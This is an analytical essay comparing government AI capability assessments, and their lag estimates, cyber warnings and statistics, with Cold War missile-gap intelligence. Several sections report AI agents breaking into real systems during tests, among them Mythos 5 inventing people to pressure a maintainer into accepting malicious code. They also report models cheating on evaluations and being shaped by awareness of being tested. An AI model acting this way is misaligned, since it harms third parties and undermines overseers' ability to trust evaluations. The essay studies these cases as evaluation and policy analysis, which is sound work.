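The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index, using a method similar to CAISI's. It found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

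The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The lag was about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks. On Epoch AI's index, it was four to five months measured against the nearest American models and six measured between trend lines. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and probably about six.

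| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and similar American models | about 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average |
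| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4–6 |
| TheZvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | at least 4, probably 6 |

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, a narrow range compared with the missile forecasts of 1960. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the long end. The estimates are not fully independent because they use some of the same public benchmarks. Developers also have an incentive to do well on those benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, but the cyber results are consistent with his suspicion.

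scaling01 also tried to estimate the figure that defenders need. If Chinese models kept improving at their recent pace, they would match Mythos Preview's overall score in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The same Chinese models can therefore be about five months behind by one definition and 11 by another.

Some published estimates give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. A small percentage can correspond to a lag of several months, especially on tests where the leading models all score highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that any single number hides differences in what the models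 can do.

### A weak rival and a dangerous product

On 17 July, six days before the joint report, the White House adviser David Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he cited Kimi K3's first place for building web pages to argue for light regulation. Less than ten months earlier, Lutnick had said that American AI dominated. Some change of tone was reasonable, because Kimi K3 was much better than the DeepSeek models of 2025. But Sacks's warning went well beyond his evidence, since a ranking for web pages can't show who is ahead in AI as a whole. TheZvi had already called the claim that China had caught up a "missile gap" style story.

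CAISI has rated the capability of Chinese models low and their security risks high. If it has erred on the lag, it has probably made the models look weaker than they are, whereas during the missile gap the Air Force overestimated what the Soviet Union could do. CAISI's reports are therefore not simple threat inflation. Its two findings can both be true, because a model that is easy to hijack endangers the people who use it even if it is mediocre at everything else. The danger that criminals will use a model to attack others, however, grows with the model's capability. Officials who warn about "Chinese AI" often don't make clear which danger they mean.

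Both findings also help American companies sell their own models. However, some of CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 favored the Chinese model. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, and CAISI judged it probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. CAISI also reported serious faults. GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop attacks on software, and it answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. An agency determined to make Chinese models look unsafe could have published only the faults.

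In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee said that Chinese models had "near-frontier performance" and posed increasing risks. They also warned that the models might behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations would not detect. This is technically plausible, because a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But no ordinary test could disprove it, which was also true of the Air Force's claim about hidden Soviet missiles.

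## The cyber warnings of 2026 and what followed

The most prominent official warnings about AI in 2026 were about American models. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public, and within days finance ministers and central bankers were discussing the danger to banks. Independent tests confirmed much of what Anthropic had written about the model's abilities, but could not show how soon serious harm would follow. AI agents did break into real systems in July, but testers rather than criminals had set them to work.

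### What Anthropic claimed and UK AISI measured

On 7 April Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers' models to catch up before long, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

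UK AISI had early access and published its own results that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish the simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

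UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on a network with no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Nobody yet knew whether it could attack well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. In May, UK AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 had also finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

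UK AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. The first rate means an increase of about 2.8 times over a year, and the second about 5.9 times. Both new models beat even the faster trend, but UK AISI couldn't tell by how much because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks. The tests made attacks look easier by leaving out defenders, but their short tasks and small computing budget also understated what the models could do.

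### The sceptics

Few experts denied that the model was an advance. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, he compared its success on an undefended network to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said many of his fellow cybersecurity professors had expected roughly this much progress.

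People who fix software for a living had a more specific objection. One researcher with early access to Mythos said that AI was already finding more flaws than anyone could deal with, and that the hard part was checking and repairing them without breaking anything. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) also quotes a former FBI official who pointed out that most attacks still didn't involve AI.

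Others suspected that the warnings were marketing. The essay *Against Credulous AI Hype* raised the possibility that Anthropic was trying to attract investors before its stock-market listing by publicising a model it wasn't ready to release. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued for almost entirely discounting AI companies' claims until someone could verify them. That is a sensible rule, but UK AISI verified some of Anthropic's claims within two weeks. Withholding the model also cost Anthropic sales, at least in the short run.

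In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) distinguished finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it, two skills that people had been arguing about as if they were one. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test building attacks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

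The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, and sceptics had a much better case here than when they dismissed Mythos Preview altogether. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

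### From a bank meeting to an export ban

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes that many of the bankers were already in Washington. The following week Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group of British financial institutions met on 22 April and said they were "prepared".

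These early warnings were reasonable. A meeting takes so little effort that even a small chance of a serious attack on a bank justifies it. Bessent's public description of a "step change in the power of one large language model", quoted in the Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*, was close to the test results. The headline was more alarming than his words.

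The tests in Executive Order 14409 were voluntary, but ten days after President Trump signed it, on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released, is built on a Mythos model but has safeguards to block hacking. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

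According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the danger, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 could do the same. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

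Kahn (2026) collected reactions to the order in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, called it "cartoonish" and pointed out that the same government was willing to export advanced AI chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected it to drive Chinese-born researchers home. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for describing its product "as a munition in every press release" until a government believed it. His argument is the best defence of the order, because officials who took the April warnings literally had reason to worry about weak safeguards. But Girnus also noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had mostly failed.

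The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. On the public evidence, the order was the year's clearest overreaction, since a narrow gap in the safeguards did not justify cutting off every foreign user. However, nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem. The administration had been in conflict with the company since February, so some critics saw the order as punishment. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not their only motive.

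While the order was in force, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected AI to transform hacking. They wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". CyberScoop, in *Intel agencies*, interpreted this to mean that models with advanced hacking skills would soon be publicly available. That forecast proved partly right within about a month, when Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, completed the simulated attack once. It still trailed the best American models at building exploits.

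### AI agents attack real systems

The spring warnings were mainly about people misusing AI. In July, however, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

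Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

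UK AISI had an incident of its own in late July, described in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

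The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters and not told the agents what was off limits. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. A rate of 10 in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary use. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. An AI institute benefits from evidence that AI is dangerous, but UK AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to tighten its own controls.

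These incidents partly answer the question UK AISI left open in April. They show that AI agents can break into some real organisations, not just imitation networks, but not how often agents would succeed against a well-defended target. The incidents were also nearly a missed warning. Critics of UK AISI's change of name had argued in 2025 that an agency looking for attackers would overlook accidents, and in these cases the testers themselves had supplied the agents, the task and the internet connection.

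### The December warnings about encryption

At the end of November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had also found weaknesses in some encryption already in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). In that notice, it called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief (2026).

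Both official statements could be true. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, so a weakness that nobody can yet exploit is still a reason to hurry. But officials did not name the affected algorithms or say whether the discovery weakened them slightly or broke them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the speculation that resulted, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

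On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to upgrade their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That is expensive, so they probably take the problem seriously. The Record (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026) reported that Britain's cyber security agency also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

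The companies had good reason to withhold their methods, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether officials exaggerated the danger or played it down. The companies also argued in their statement against slowing this kind of research, and a serious but manageable threat suits that argument.

### Which claims held up

The table sets the main claims beside the interests of the people who made them, including the sceptics.

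| Claim | Who made it | What they stood to gain | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is a leap in exploiting flaws | Anthropic | Customers and investors | Borne out by tests |
| It is a leap in finding flaws | Anthropic | Customers and investors | Unclear, since earlier models were already good at it |
| Advanced hacking skills will spread within months | Five Eyes agencies | Attention to their advice | Partly borne out by Kimi K3 |
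| Foreigners' use of Fable 5 endangers national security | Commerce Department | Control over a company the administration distrusted | None made public |
| Mythos is mostly hype | Some sceptics | Readers, or customers for rival security products | Wrong about exploiting flaws |
| Some current encryption has new-found weaknesses | Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA | Freedom to continue the research; faster upgrades | Confirmed by Britain, but the severity is secret |
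| Misuse could cause severe damage | Anthropic and finance officials | Customers; protection from blame for a missed warning | Untested on a large scale |

The last claim matters most to the public. In May Google announced the first known case of a major criminal group using AI to find a previously unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale. The case shows the fear was realistic, but one planned operation can't show how common such attacks will become.

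Even a year without disasters would be hard to interpret. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while its partners repaired their software, so the warning may have prevented them. OpenAI did release GPT-5.5, and no catastrophe had followed by June. This is only a partial check, because GPT-5.5 was worse at building exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received. A better test will come when criminals can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview and remove its safeguards. If the analyst scaling01's projection for Chinese models is right, that could happen in about March 2027.

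## Applying intelligence standards to AI risk assessments

Directive 203 does not bind either AI institute. UK AISI is British, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. Under ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules cover an office outside the intelligence agencies only if the president designates it as one of them, or if the Director of National Intelligence and the head of its department do so jointly. Both institutes could still follow the standards voluntarily, and they have little guidance of their own on explaining what a test result means. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excluded the interpretation of results from its shared best practice and left the special problems of testing AI agents, as in simulated attacks, to other guides. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from early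 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### What the standards would demand

The table checks the joint UK–US report on Kimi K3 against the directive's main standards.

| Standard | What the report includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Who wrote the exploit benchmark; that the model's hosting limited the choice of tests | Who hosted the model and why this limited the tests |
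| Uncertainty | 95 percent error bars on the exploit scores | An interval for the one complete run in ten; any level of confidence |
| Assumptions | Several differences between the simulated network and a real one | How much those differences weaken the conclusion |
| Alternatives | None | Other explanations for the complete run, such as cheating |
| Change from earlier judgments | Four closed models had already completed the attack | What changed when the institutes updated the report on 12 August |
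| Accuracy | A clear statement of what the model can do | How likely anyone is to do it, and by when |

Other testers do better on some of these points. In an AI report, the sources are the tests and the developer who supplied the model. METR (2026) opened its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 by stating that it had worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Some details are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that developers give such details to an independent body, such as an AI institute, and print that body's statement in their report.

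Error bars show how much a score might vary by chance, but not how well the test reflects real attacks. A confidence level would cover that second kind of uncertainty. UK AISI came close to stating one in July, when it called its simulated attacks "weaker evidence" than its short tasks. An institute that used formal confidence levels would need to define them first. The directive never defined them, and according to the National Intelligence University, agencies have used them inconsistently as a result.

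*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind using tests to show that a model is safe. One is that a model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous thing either. Showing that a model is dangerous requires the converse, that a model that passes can also do the dangerous thing. Both assumptions can be wrong for the same test. A simulated attack might be too easy because nobody defends the network, and it might also fail models that could have attacked a real network in a way the designers didn't think of.

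UK AISI considered alternative explanations for models stalling partway through a simulated attack, and wrote that it could not tell from the data whether a model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. A model may also succeed by cheating rather than through skill. *Updates on AISI's work* reports cheating in all of UK AISI's cyber capability evaluations, and UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitor may miss some cases.

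A change of judgment is harder to explain in AI testing because the tests change as well as the models. UK AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare the results with those from 2025. It has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes both their measured capability and how fast frontier models seem to be improving.

The accuracy standard requires analysts not to avoid difficult judgments. METR's November summary made one, but it mixed confidence with likelihood by saying "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research and development. The directive keeps the two in separate sentences to prevent this confusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its main claims with terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" and has a section on limitations. "Somewhat likely" is not on the directive's scale, so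 readers can't look up the percentage it represents.

### One complete run in ten

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from a single complete run in ten that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. To see how much ten runs can show, suppose the model's true success rate on this test is p. The exact 95 percent interval contains every value of p that fits the result reasonably well. At the lower limit, one or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

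1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.003.

At the upper limit, one success or none would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.445.

The interval therefore runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent, the same limits as in McGill University's *95% Confidence Intervals for a proportion based on an observed proportion y/n*. The usual textbook formula gives −9 to 29 percent, but a success rate cannot be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula usually makes small tests look much more precise than they are. They consider the exact method too cautious and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is still very wide here, at about 2 to 40 percent. GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with an exact interval of 7 to 65 percent, so the counts of complete runs do not establish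 that it is better than Kimi K3. The average number of steps is a better basis for comparing models because it uses all ten runs.

The institutes' conclusion is consistent with the wide interval, because one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. One successful flight in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union had a working ICBM, but not how many missiles it would build. Similarly, the single success does not show how often attacks would work. An attacker who tried 1,000 networks like the simulated one could expect anywhere from about 3 to 445 successes. Each attempt would be cheap, since UK AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46.

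Real networks differ from the simulated one, however. Applying the result to them means assuming that:

- the complete run was a genuine attack and not a shortcut;
- other networks are similar to this one, which the model attacked in all ten runs;
- a real network contains a route to the attacker's goal, as this one did by design;
- nobody is defending the network or responding to alarms;
- the attacker already has a way in, such as a stolen password.

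The institutes stated most of these assumptions in their report. If any of them is wrong, the model is probably less dangerous than the test suggests. The test could also understate the danger, because a skilled attacker might use better tools or give the model more than the 100 million tokens (units of text) it had for each run.

Written to the directive's standards, the finding might read:

> Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts. This result is consistent with a success rate on the test of 0.3 to 45 percent. The model could likely also take over some small real networks with no active defenders, if an attacker gave it access. We have low confidence in this judgment because we tested only one network, which was designed so that the attack could be completed. We assume that many small organisations have similar weaknesses. If they don't, most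 such attacks will fail. The model may also have succeeded because of a flaw peculiar to our test. Four closed models had already completed this attack, but anyone will soon be able to download Kimi K3 and remove its safeguards. We would raise our estimate if the model succeeded against copies of real companies' networks and lower it if the model failed. The test gives no evidence of whether criminals plan to use the model.

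"Likely" means 55 to 80 percent on the directive's scale. The term is only an illustration here, and a tester who knew more about small companies' networks might choose another. The institutes would also need to state whether anyone had checked the log of the complete run for cheating.

The rewritten finding reaches nearly the same conclusion as the original, which was already careful. It adds the range of success rates, the level of confidence and the evidence that would change the judgment. It is also much longer, so a busy official is more likely to skip the qualifications.

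Neither version recommends restricting the model. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators should identify the risks but leave democratic governments to weigh them against the benefits.

### Where AI testing differs from intelligence analysis

The institutes could narrow the range of success rates by running the test more times. Ten successes in 100 attempts would give an exact interval of 5 to 18 percent, and at GLM-5.2's price the extra 90 runs would cost about $4,000. UK AISI has released a tool that repeats a test until the result is precise enough. Intelligence agencies could not have improved their estimates of Soviet missiles for so little money. But more runs on the same network would not show whether it resembles real ones. For that, the institutes would need more networks, which take experts to build.

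Repeating a test does not fix weak elicitation. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a model may fail only because the tester gave it poor tools or too little time. Institutes should therefore usually be less confident in a finding that a model can't do something than in a finding that it can. The directive's rule on describing methods would at least make them explain how hard they had tried to get the model to succeed.

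Developers control access to unreleased models and may also influence the text of reports about them. The Soviet government, by contrast, hid its missiles but never edited American estimates of them. Companies have legitimate reasons to review a draft, such as correcting factual errors and protecting trade secrets. METR disclosed its arrangement with Anthropic and approved the final text, but readers cannot see what Anthropic changed. An institute could publish a list of the changes a developer requested, omitting any trade secrets.

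One unusual difference is that a model may suspect it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 and, in 43 percent of the transcripts, found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

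A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, which would make it look safer than it is, or worse, because it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reconstructs the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a public software project. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model thought it was in a simulation.

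The directive partly addresses this problem by listing "possible denial and deception" among the things analysts should consider when describing a source. India's planners, for example, knew in 1998 that satellites were watching them. An institute could similarly report how often a model suspected it was being tested and lower its confidence in the results accordingly. Such suspicion matters most in tests of how a model chooses to behave, since it affects capability tests only if the model deliberately underperforms.

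### Proposals for outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres assess the government's AI evaluations. It concedes that this would take extra time and money, but argues that the burden is manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings. Reviewing the classified cyber benchmark once would not delay any releases, but reviewing every model would use up some of the 30 days that the government has for testing under the June order.

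*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives could make its review less credible. Using these conditions to choose which cases to assess would limit the cost. The warnings about Mythos and the order against Fable 5 met all three, while an ordinary update to a weak model would meet none.

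A second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would have a federal body accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so developers could no longer choose their own auditors. Industry fees would fund the scheme. Participation would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out.

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center", where government and company staff would share secret information about threats and test models together. The centre would begin with biological weapons and other dangers that existing bodies don't cover. It could fill the gap at the end of the rewritten finding, because testers know what a model can do and intelligence agencies may know who is trying to misuse it. It might also prevent a repeat of the British failure over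 Iraq, when MI6 kept a crucial report from the government's weapons experts.

Hersman acknowledges serious obstacles. Security clearances are slow and would be open only to American citizens, and a company that shares weapons-related findings can face prosecution under export-control law. Some of the changes may need legislation. The centre would probably be better at preventing missed warnings than at catching exaggeration, because its members would all come from agencies that look for threats or companies that sell the models, and few outsiders could read its work. The centre would also need a way to record dissents, which Hersman's proposal does not mention.

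Publicly scoring forecasts would be the easiest check. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that track records for forecasts based on AI evaluations did not yet exist. They doubted there would be time to build one before models became dangerous, and warned that a new algorithm could make the forecasts wrong. However, new models now appear every few months, so an institute can collect results quickly. In July, UK AISI wrote that it was uncertain whether the gap between open and closed models would change. It could instead have given a probability that an open model would complete the institute's simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts by the end of the year, and then run the test.

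Capability forecasts are also easier to score than harm forecasts, because a warning may prevent an attack but doesn't make the next model worse at hacking. An institute that sets, answers and marks its own questions could choose easy ones, so outsiders should help choose the questions. If some forecasts must stay secret, the institute can still publish the overall score, as researchers did for the Canadian intelligence analysts.

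## What the precedents predict for AI institutes

In July 2022, before either institute existed, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI could repeat the missile gap. They described two "mistaken sprints", one to build an atomic bomb before Germany and one to catch up with Soviet missiles. In both cases Americans raced an enemy who had decided to give up or wait, and very destructive weapons arrived sooner than necessary.

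Belfield and Ruhl thought this mistake was especially likely with AI, because software is harder to verify than older military technology. As the AI expert Missy Cummings had pointed out, a government can also fake an advance in AI fairly easily and frighten its rivals into spending heavily to match something that doesn't exist. Belfield and Ruhl were therefore wary of warnings about an "AI gap" with China, and their remedy was better intelligence.

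Their history is a little oversimplified. Relying on Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, they write that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, but the September estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. Their version makes the mistake look easier to correct than it was.

*Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023) describes a similar danger. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who set up and led two of the Pentagon's AI organisations, told senators that exaggerated claims about AI, and confusion about other countries' military progress, were "fueling a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". Each side might then rush out systems that it had not properly tested. He dismissed the idea that America had "lost" an AI race to China, and he was still challenging the story of an arms race in a podcast interview, CNAS's *Scaling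 Laws* (2025). But he also asked for much more military spending on AI, so someone can doubt a rival's lead without favouring a slowdown.

Shanahan also wanted the agencies to keep up-to-date assessments comparing the United States with China and Russia, which National Intelligence Estimates don't do.

### Does predicting a security takeover bring it about?

Anton Leicht argued instead, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), that expecting AI to be securitised was helping to make it happen. By securitisation he meant moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to the national security agencies. He saw little sign of this in American budgets or official speeches at the time, yet many people were treating it as certain. Some of them stood to gain from it. Large developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, defence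 companies could win contracts, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who disliked regulation. Everyone else then adjusted to the change they expected, which made it more likely. One such adjustment was to "rename the safety institute", as Britain had done a month earlier.

By the summer of 2026, Leicht's *Locked Down* expected securitisation to go ahead and considered the case for it too strong to oppose directly. This outcome fits his theory of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the models became dangerous and governments reacted. AI agents had broken into real companies by then, and Leicht's own change of mind gives the simpler explanation some support.

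Some evidence also suggests that an official body's mandate affects how it describes AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded the language of 25 texts by American officials, experts and journalists. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 11 percent of the codings concerned militarisation and 3 percent regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, 2 percent concerned militarisation and 20 percent regulation. The commission also mentioned China 696 times.

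The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the mandate, because the two texts come from different administrations and ChatGPT was released between them. CAISI could provide a better test because the same institute received a new mandate in 2025, so a researcher could code its reports from before and after the change.

### What a security framing brings

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to treat AI as a risk to manage rather than an enemy to defeat, but they concede that measures taken for national security can protect everyone. A government that fears biological attacks may make developers limit what their models can do in biology. One that wants to stop China from copying American models may demand better protection for the model files, which also keeps them from criminals.

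Security concerns also give officials access to models. No law requires American developers to consult the government before a release, but Leicht writes that they now do, partly because they fear what officials might do otherwise and partly because they are increasingly alarmed by their own products. Security concerns also bring useful attention. According to Leicht, small banks' worries about hacking drew in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would not normally deal with AI models.

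The history supports this view more than critics of securitisation usually admit. Intelligence agencies settled the missile gap dispute by taking secret photographs from space, which journalists and professors could not have done.

Some analysts think complacency is still the greater danger. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to American security, and The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies' annual assessment understates cyber risks. In June, officials gave these analysts some support by telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that China and Japan had gained on the best American models faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. If so, the agencies had underestimated foreign AI, but the officials cited no earlier forecast, so outsiders cannot check by how much.

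The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) finds exaggeration on both sides of the debate about military AI. Companies have claimed that their language models can immediately replace human analysts. Critics have warned that such models escalate simulated crises, often to nuclear war. The article reports that telling a model to "be cautious" could significantly reduce the escalation. This shows how much an alarming result can depend on a tester's instructions, though it doesn't make the models safe to use in a crisis. The article recommends that the Pentagon build its own technical team to check such claims, much the same remedy that Belfield and Ruhl proposed.

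### Six conditions, one by one

Six features of the older cases made errors more likely. The table gives a judgment on whether each applies to the AI institutes, which error it predicts and what would count against the prediction.

| Condition | CAISI | UK AISI | Predicted error | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce evidence | Only for models it cannot run, and for how people will use them | The same | Large errors in either direction | Errors just as large on models that testers can run |
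| More blame for misses than for false alarms | Partly | Mostly | Too many warnings | Real dangers missed more often than harmless models flagged |
| Interested sources | Yes | Yes | Findings that suit the developers who give access | Reports that those developers dispute |
| One dominant customer | Yes | Partly | Findings that suit current policy | Published findings that embarrass the government |
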